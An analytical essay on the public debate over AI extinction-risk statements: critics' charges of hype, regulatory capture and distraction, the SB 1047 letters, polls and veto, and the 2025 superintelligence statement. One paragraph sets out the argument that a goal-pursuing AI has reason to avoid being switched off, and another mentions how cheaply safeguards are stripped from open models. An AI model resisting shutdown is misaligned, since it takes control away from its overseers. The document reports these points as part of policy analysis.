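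Some thought the press had overdone the story, but CNN complained in a media newsletter that news organisations had treated the warning as "just another headline" and that some had left it off their home pages. CNN's writer, too, attributed the alarm first of all to "top industry leaders".

The heads of three leading labs had joined the safety advocates, which made it harder for reporters to present the debate as a conflict between advocates and industry. Their critics were AI ethics researchers, who wanted tighter control of the companies, and investors and rival technologists, who wanted looser control. These critics agreed on little except that the executives had an ulterior motive, so coverage focused on motive. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), which appeared the next day, quotes five critics. Only Rofer disputed the danger itself. The others questioned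 what the executives wanted, or why they said so little about the harm their products were already doing.

### The warning as advertising

The simplest charge is that the warning is a sales pitch. A product that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily powerful. Businesses want powerful products and fear falling behind competitors who have them, and investors want shares in the companies that make them. The executives who give the warning sell such products, so their warning raises demand, and the public should discount it as they would any advertisement.

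Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In an April column quoted by Salon, Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times* had argued that such warnings served OpenAI's business. The company was betting its future on contracts with large companies, he wrote, and had to convince them that they would not survive the coming upheaval unless they became customers. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight, although he also told *Popular Science* that most of them meant well.

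Marc Andreessen thought the executives wanted prestige. In his essay, he quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Hendrycks had made the comparison easier to draw by quoting Oppenheimer in the press release.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, doubt that talk of extinction has brought in much investment. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They also point out that warnings don't always make the product look good. Some researchers worry that fairly ordinary models could help people make biological weapons, a risk that a company gains little by advertising.

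Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the warnings brought in some extra money, and they cite no study that measured this. A bigger weakness of the charge that the warnings serve the companies is that it explains, at most, why three chief executives signed. It does not explain why Hinton gave up a job at Google to say the same thing, or why professors with no AI products to sell agreed with him. Companies are not neutral sources on the products they sell, but their warnings may still be true, and independent evidence might support them.

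Both sides also cite the history of other industries. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products, so it is strange to suppose that AI executives would exaggerate theirs for profit. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, starts from the same fact but concludes that the AI companies have found a "radically new strategy". Cigarette makers met in New York in 1953 and decided to ask for more research, and even the nuclear industry never boasted of catastrophes. He thinks AI executives talk about future dangers because it makes present ones look small. Critics accuse companies of protecting their business whether they play a risk down or up, so we can infer little about the executives' motives from their signatures alone. The rules they support and oppose once a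 legislature proposes some would be better evidence.

### Baptists and bootleggers

That is where Andreessen directed most of his criticism. His firm, a16z, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) on 6 June, a week after the statement. He told a podcast that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the*).

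Andreessen's argument is about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He borrows an idea that economists use to explain why reforms go wrong. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers gained from it because it removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear extinction ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. The Baptists supply the moral case, but the bootleggers win because they shape the details. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger.

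Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying in the podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody can enter the business without "fleets of lawyers" and a staff of former officials.

Some evidence supported the part about executives. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed regulation, and he supported licences. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, made a similar objection to licensing in a statement to the Senate. He warned that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers", and asked for rules that would open up the market and protect people from harm. Altman's support for regulation was also selective. The tech writer Robert Bateman pointed out that, a few weeks before signing, Altman had talked about leaving the European market over a proposal to make companies disclose their training data.

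There is good reason to examine any licence that OpenAI supports, but its support is weak evidence for Andreessen's view that the danger is imaginary. A rule can be useful and also suit large firms. Drug trials cost so much that small companies struggle to bring a medicine to market, but the trials also keep out medicines that don't work. The extinction statement did not mention licences, and many of its signatories had no company to protect.

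Andreessen accepts that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", and he also argues about the danger itself. AI is mathematics and code, he writes, and will not "come alive any more than your toaster will". Researchers who worry about control don't usually suppose that it will. The argument that Swoboda and colleagues lay out begins with people specifying a goal badly. A system that pursues almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, and this requires no feelings or will to live. Andreessen has a better point when he asks what observation would prove the worriers wrong, and when anyone would know that the danger was near. The one-sentence extinction statement answers neither question.

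Andreessen then writes that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities and campaign groups pay them "to be doomers". The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links behind this charge and found a Stanford report that listed many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when he imagines it teaching children but treats it as merely a computer program when he imagines it doing harm.

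Andreessen's test also applies to Andreessen himself. His firm, a16z, invests in start-ups, which would bear the cost of the rules he opposes. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", but LeCun worked for a competitor of all three. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio has complained of powerful lobbies working against regulation. All of these people may well be sincere. a16z has since used the Baptists and bootleggers argument again, this time against advocacy groups in general, in an article that also explains why the firm built its own political programme. The charge of capture came back in July 2026, in a dispute over open weights.

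### Distraction from present harms

AI ethics researchers had a different complaint, which some of them had made before the statement appeared. Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to the problems of today. In June, the editors of the journal *Nature* told their readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from *Nature* and other sources as follows:

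1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the debate about policy while they call for self-regulation. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. And it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

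This version contradicts Andreessen's on regulation. *Nature*'s editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", while Andreessen thought it would soon bring far too much regulation. The two views would be compatible if the warnings led to strict rules for hypothetical models and none for existing ones, but critics who make both charges ought to explain which rules they expect.

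Kayser-Bril tries to show the distraction happening. He writes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months after that, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. He doubts that the executives planned this together, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. But this sequence of events doesn't show that the statement changed anyone's mind about the law. A politician could have wanted weaker rules for other reasons, such as competition with the United States and China, and the EU still adopted the Act in 2024.

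The philosopher Huw Price thought that *Nature*'s editors had made a basic mistake about risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals on the booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to wait, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. Price suggests that a danger to the whole species should be no more likely than a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in 10 million, and he regards even this as a very crude upper limit.

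The two sides therefore carry different burdens of proof. People who want others to take the danger seriously need only show that it isn't negligible, while those who want to dismiss it need to be almost certain. Price did not think that *Nature*'s editors could have had the expertise to be that certain. He also thought decision makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on whether the advice is credible.

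One objection to the principle is that anybody could stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Such estimates are uncertain, and Andreessen would say that nobody can test them, but NASA's engineers had no large trials either, and someone still had to decide whether to launch.

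Price argues convincingly against the advice to stop talking about extinction, though he has less of an answer for critics who accept the topic but think it gets too much attention. His principle implies that a regulator shouldn't ignore a 5 percent risk of extinction, but not how many of her 40 staff she should take off a welfare algorithm that is already refusing people money. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, and recommends that the same community study both kinds of risk. Hendrycks likewise said it would be reckless to ignore present harms. In their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that work on present problems could also help to prevent extinction. Rules that make companies test their models and hold them responsible for the results would probably serve both purposes, but other measures would not. Swoboda and colleagues give the example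 of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues accept hardly any of the four effects. They say executives were prominent in policy debates long before this because they are rich and powerful. Companies still respond quickly to present embarrassments. In 2024, for example, Google took an image generator offline after it produced inaccurate historical pictures. Politicians also still address present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed several laws on fake content the same year he vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's AI summit in November 2023 concentrated on existential risk, but compare it to a climate summit that puts warming ahead of air pollution. Citing a review from 2023, they add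 that funding for AI ethics organisations has continued and that web searches on AI ethics have held steady or grown.

These examples refute the claim that talk of extinction has pushed everything else aside, but they can't show how much attention bias or surveillance would have received without the statement. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after the release of ChatGPT, so searches for a topic could rise and still be lower than they would otherwise have been. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "some distraction".

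### What happens when people read about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the argument in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

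One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

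The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
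| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of their impact in the second experiment fell, and that drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

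This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least right afterwards. But the main questions let participants rate every danger highly, whereas newspaper editors have to choose which stories go on the front page. The control group read nothing, so some of the differences might come from reading anything about AI.

The critics were mostly worried about institutions. Baker was concerned about regulators as well as the public, and *Nature*'s editors about who gets to take part in the policy debate. An experiment with headlines can't show whether a foundation moved grants from research on discrimination to research on extinction, whether a parliamentary committee spent its hearings on future models, or whose experts a minister invited. Testing for such changes would require grant records, committee agendas and witness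 lists from before and after May 2023, and a way to separate the statement's effect from ChatGPT's.

Some members of the public object to the statement's priorities, as the critics do. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of respondents agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other things mattered more, often mentioning climate change.

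### Two letters in reply

BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, answered with its own letter. It began collecting signatures on 7 June 2023 and had more than 1,370 when it announced the result. The signatories said that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about its development and use. They asked for professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. BCS said the letter was meant to counter "AI doom", and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI. As a professional body, BCS could benefit from such licensing, so Andreessen would presumably have called it a "bootlegger", his term for those who support regulation because they profit from it.

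The BBC's headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, left out the letter's condition about good decisions. That condition brings the letter closer to the extinction statement than it looks, since hardly anyone who signed the statement thought a catastrophe would follow from good decisions. The letter's flat denial of the risk, in its first clause, is harder to defend. By Price's reasoning, the denial needs much stronger evidence than a claim that some risk exists, and the letter offered none.

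Late in 2023, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually drew 1,821 signatures. The signatories borrowed the phrase "global priority" and applied it to openness, transparency and broad access. They admitted that criminals can abuse openly available models, but thought that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that it was "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

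LeCun, Andrew Ng and a partner at Andreessen's firm signed Mozilla's statement. So did Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, who had spent years criticising the industry's products and claims. The signatories said openly that they disagreed about how companies should release open-source AI. Mozilla brought together people with different worries by leaving out the details that would have divided them, as Hendrycks had done in May. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, signed both statements, which were compatible.

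## The 2024 letters for and against California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety left remedies out of its extinction statement so that more people would sign, but legislation has to include them. In 2024 the organisation's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill that consisted almost entirely of remedies. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February as SB 1047. By September companies, investors, professors, members of Congress and lab employees had written letters about the bill, and anyone could check their claims against its text.

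### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, or spent over $10 million adapting such a model. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to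 public safety, the attorney general could have sought civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

### Who wrote, and for which side

Investors began campaigning against the bill early. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter from young companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them in opposing it, calling it "well-intentioned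 but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Researchers at Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven campuses of the University of California also wrote against the bill, according to the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it in a commentary for *Fortune*.

Eminent scientists also supported the bill. On 7 August, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would need no licence and would assess their own risks. They gave the letter to TIME as an exclusive. A week later, Bengio (2024) answered Li in *Fortune*, beginning with his respect for her work. Elon Musk also supported the bill, though he said it was a "tough call".

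In July, Fortune described safety experts "pitted against some of tech's top venture capitalists". Wiener himself framed the debate as a conflict, comparing the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. By August there were experts on both sides. The Markup (2024) reported that two "godfathers of AI", Hinton and Bengio, supported the bill, while AI's "godmother", Li, opposed it.

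The lab employees who signed in September risked more than most signatories. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 current and former employees. Of these, 37 still worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Professors usually lose nothing by signing an open letter, but these people were publicly contradicting their employers, so their signatures are better evidence of what they believed.

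Two of the former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June. All 13 signatories of that letter had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to stop making staff promise not to criticise them, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. They made the first request because OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to sign such a promise. SB 1047 would have turned part of the letter into law. Developers could not have stopped employees from telling the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a serious danger, or punished them for doing so, but this protection did not cover telling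 the press.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the extinction statement, and on 21 August 2024 both companies sent letters about SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. Jason Kwon wrote for OpenAI that the company supported the goal of developing frontier systems safely but opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) mainly objected that the federal government should write such rules, and said little about whether the bill's tests were too hard or too expensive.

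OpenAI had been more willing to sign a letter in March, *Build AI for a Better Future*, which the investment firm SV Angel organised. Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face were also among the first signatories. They pledged to build AI that improves people's lives, but made no commitment that an outsider could check. The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, parodied the letter and attributed it to the "AI Safety" crowd. Many people wrote to her that the investors and the safety advocates were different groups. Bender replied that some people had signed both this letter and the 2023 pause letter, and that the two camps talk to each other about the technology and ignore the people it harms. Five months later, the specific requirements of SB 1047 divided the signatories of such vague letters.

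In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form but would if legislators made the changes it listed. It wanted the state to hold a company liable if a catastrophe happened and the company's safety protocol had been poor, rather than enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. It also wanted to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted many of these changes on 15 August. Anthropic then told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although "we are not certain of this".

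Writers described Anthropic's position differently. AIPI's *Poll*, an early August press release from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants strict regulation, listed Anthropic among the major companies lobbying against the bill. After the second letter, Garrison Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic had come "just short of endorsing" it, while Fortune reported that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose it. Fortune's description is the most accurate. Andreessen had predicted that the big labs would welcome regulation because it kept out competitors, but Anthropic's hesitant approval was the most favorable response any of them gave SB 1047.

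### Could developers go to jail?

Y Combinator made the most alarming claim, warning in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. This had some basis in the bill, since perjury can carry a prison sentence and the 3 July version would have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year "under penalty of perjury" that the company was complying.

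But Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false" and wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". The legal test quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) supports him, because it requires the accused to have said that something was true while knowing it was false. An ordinary programmer would not have signed anything. An executive could have faced prosecution for swearing that her company had tested a model when she knew it hadn't, but not if the company had tested the model honestly and missed a danger.

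Y Combinator's claim was therefore false, but a16z was more careful. a16z wrote that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator, which is true if the developer does it knowingly. Wiener called a similar a16z statement misleading but conceded that people who intentionally lied to the government would be criminally liable.

Some start-up founders worried, more reasonably, about the bill's perjury clause. Chris Lengerich of Context Fund complained in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* about having to declare, under penalty of perjury and before training began, whether a model would have hazardous capabilities, which he thought nobody could know. Someone who doesn't know the answer can hardly lie about it, but may still be reluctant to sign. Brookings also mentions a fear that an ambitious prosecutor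 might abuse the clause, though prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury because intent is hard to prove.

Anthropic had asked legislators to remove the word "perjury" because the bill didn't need it, and they did so in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that executives would now submit a "statement of compliance", and existing law on false documents would cover any lies. After that change, the jail claim had no basis in the bill.

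Reporters handled the claim with varying care. Politico's California newsletter, in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), attributed it to the start-ups and explained that it rested on the yearly certification. Transformer printed the claim and then Wiener's denial. Pirate Wires (2024), two days before the amendments, only listed "criminal penalties" among the things critics disliked. Reporters could have done more than quote both parties, the usual way to be fair, because the answer was in one clause of a public bill and the definition of perjury. Brookings set out both the clause and the definition on 27 September, when Newsom had three days left to decide.

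### The better objections

Opponents had stronger arguments than this one, and the most detailed concerned open weights. Wiener repeatedly said that the bill exempted start-ups, but Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that this might not protect them. She wrote in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies release them. If the original developer is liable for what strangers do with a model, it may stop releasing models, and start-ups would lose models they depend on even though the bill never mentions them.

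Li and Lofgren also objected to the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", but for different reasons. Lofgren thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system if its developer could turn it off at any time. Li thought the requirement would kill open-source AI, since a developer can't control a model after releasing it. Wiener had already written in July that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control and that this had always been his intention, but the bill was less clear than his letter. The July version defined a full shutdown as stopping any of several things, one of which was "a covered model", with no mention of who controlled it. The final version reads "a covered model controlled by a developer". Li had published her commentary before that change, so it is unfair to group her reading with the jail claim.

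Developers of open models could still face liability after the amendment. Brookings notes that people have stripped the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model with safeguards so easy to remove was not reasonable care. Supporters could answer that a company should not release such a model. The disagreement is then about whether the benefits of open models are worth the risk, rather than about what the bill means. On that question, Lofgren could cite a recent federal report that advised against restricting open models for the time being.

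OpenAI's argument about federal authority is sound in principle. Federal agencies have the experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. Anthropic partly agreed but feared that Congress would not act in time, and Bengio and colleagues described Congress as gridlocked. The federal bills that OpenAI said it supported would have backed a national AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. They were no substitute for SB 1047, because none of them would have required a lab to test a model before releasing it.

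The third objection was that the state should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans can be held accountable for discrimination, but the same model might also have harmless uses, such as writing poems. Lofgren added that the science of testing was still new, so the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist. She also thought the bill favoured hypothetical dangers over discrimination and deepfakes. *Nature*'s editors had made a similar complaint the year before.

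Anthropic gave the best answer to the argument for regulating uses. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody blames the manufacturer, who could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so it has a duty to consider misuse and take reasonable steps against it. A law about uses would also do little to deter a terrorist who is already breaking the law. Bengio and colleagues were less convincing when they wrote that companies should not mind being accountable for a risk they considered science fiction, because a company that thinks the danger is imaginary still has to pay for the protocols and the auditors.

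Lovely's article in *The American Prospect* examined motives. He calculated that Lofgren and two other Silicon Valley representatives who signed the letter to Newsom had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software firms, including the firms' employees. This was worth reporting, but it doesn't show whether Lofgren was right about open models.

### Polls for every purpose

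Both sides said voters agreed with them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Respondents read that companies would test the most powerful AI for risks such as biological weapons and add "reasonable safeguards", but they read no argument against the idea. Another of the bill's sponsors used almost the same wording in YouGov's national *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

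CalChamber publicised a very different poll just before the final votes (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Respondents first read that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question about the bill did not mention safety, and Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question". A fine of that size was possible, but only for a company that had spent at least $100 million on a model, and legislators had removed the proposed agency from the bill before the chamber publicised the results.

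AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included arguments from both sides. After critics complained about its polling, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll, 2024 | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Tests to prevent catastrophe, no objections | 77% | not given |
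| AIPI, July | Arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Fines, bureaucrats and departing companies | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September | Tests to prevent catastrophe, no objections | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Arguments for and against, agreed with a critic | 62% | 25% |

Support for SB 1047 in polls ranged from 28 to 78 percent. Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so they were judging the description they were given. YouGov also asked whether Newsom should sign it, without offering a "not sure" option, and 80 percent said he should.

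The joint poll is the best of these because a critic helped to write it. It also shows that support weakened easily. When respondents considered fuller arguments, 54 percent agreed with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they learned which politicians, newspapers and scientists were on each side, the gap narrowed to 48 against 33. Supporters still led in every version. The main question listed harm to open-source AI and the concentration of power as objections. A warning about lost jobs, like the one in CalChamber's poll, might have turned more people against the bill.

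### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while the bill put strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large one. His point about small models is an argument for a broader law, which the investors and trade groups had not asked for.

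It is hard to know how much the letters influenced Newsom, since a16z and Y Combinator had also hired lobbyists with ties to him. The letters' effect on the bill's wording is easier to trace, and it lasted into the next bill. On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite his objection to judging models by size. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. It drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audits and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

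This time Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill outright, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had requested in July 2024 in place of 72 hours. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment addressed the fear behind the jail claim by exempting statements a company made reasonably and in good faith from the ban on false statements.

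## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its celebrity signatories

The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 lets companies build any model they like, as long as they publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Three weeks later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a far stricter measure, a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and set two conditions for lifting it. Its signatories included Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and many reporters began their stories with the celebrities.

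### The two conditions

The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that companies will develop superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough on its own to lift it.

The institute set no threshold for either condition. It did not say which scientists count, although experts' worry about catastrophe varies with how well they know AI safety research. It also did not say whether the public means Americans or everybody, or who would measure its support. A reader of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever satisfied both conditions.

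The first condition is also strict because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which depends on the people doing the work as well as on the engineering. A researcher could believe that a careful team might build it safely and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would.

Critics of the 2023 pause letter had attacked its GPT-4 threshold and six-month term, and the new statement has neither. The signatories wanted to prevent AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so a lab could keep training larger models until one seemed likely to reach that level. Mowshowitz, who signed, placed the statement between the pause letter and the extinction statement. He pointed out that its loudest opponents thought superintelligence was years away, so by their own forecast the prohibition would affect hardly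 anyone for some time. Somebody would still have to decide when a new model came too close, and the signatories did not say how.

The signatories did not agree on what to call their demand. The launch press release is now on the institute's website as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In it, Stuart Russell wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". The statement's text supports Tegmark, because it calls for a prohibition, though one that could later be lifted.

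### Who signed and who did not

Like the organisers of the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its preamble that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared its concern. It had gathered a wide range of them. The first ten names on the website were Bengio, Hinton and Russell; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson; the conservative broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties; and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan came further down. The press release described them as "digital safety advocates" and listed them after two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and the musician will.i.am.

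The organisers particularly wanted signatories from across the political spectrum. In the Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter.

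The heads of the frontier labs did not sign, although Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement and Elon Musk had signed the pause letter. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but had not expected them to sign, because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". Unlike the extinction statement, which made no specific demands of them, this one called for a ban on what several of them said they were trying to build. Few signatories had formal power over the question. Bannon, Rice, Mullen and Crowley had all left office, although Don Beyer, a serving Democratic congressman, signed, as did several British and European parliamentarians.

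A week before the statement, the White House's AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. That charge is hard to make against the statement's signatories, because no head of a frontier lab was among them.

### Fame and expertise

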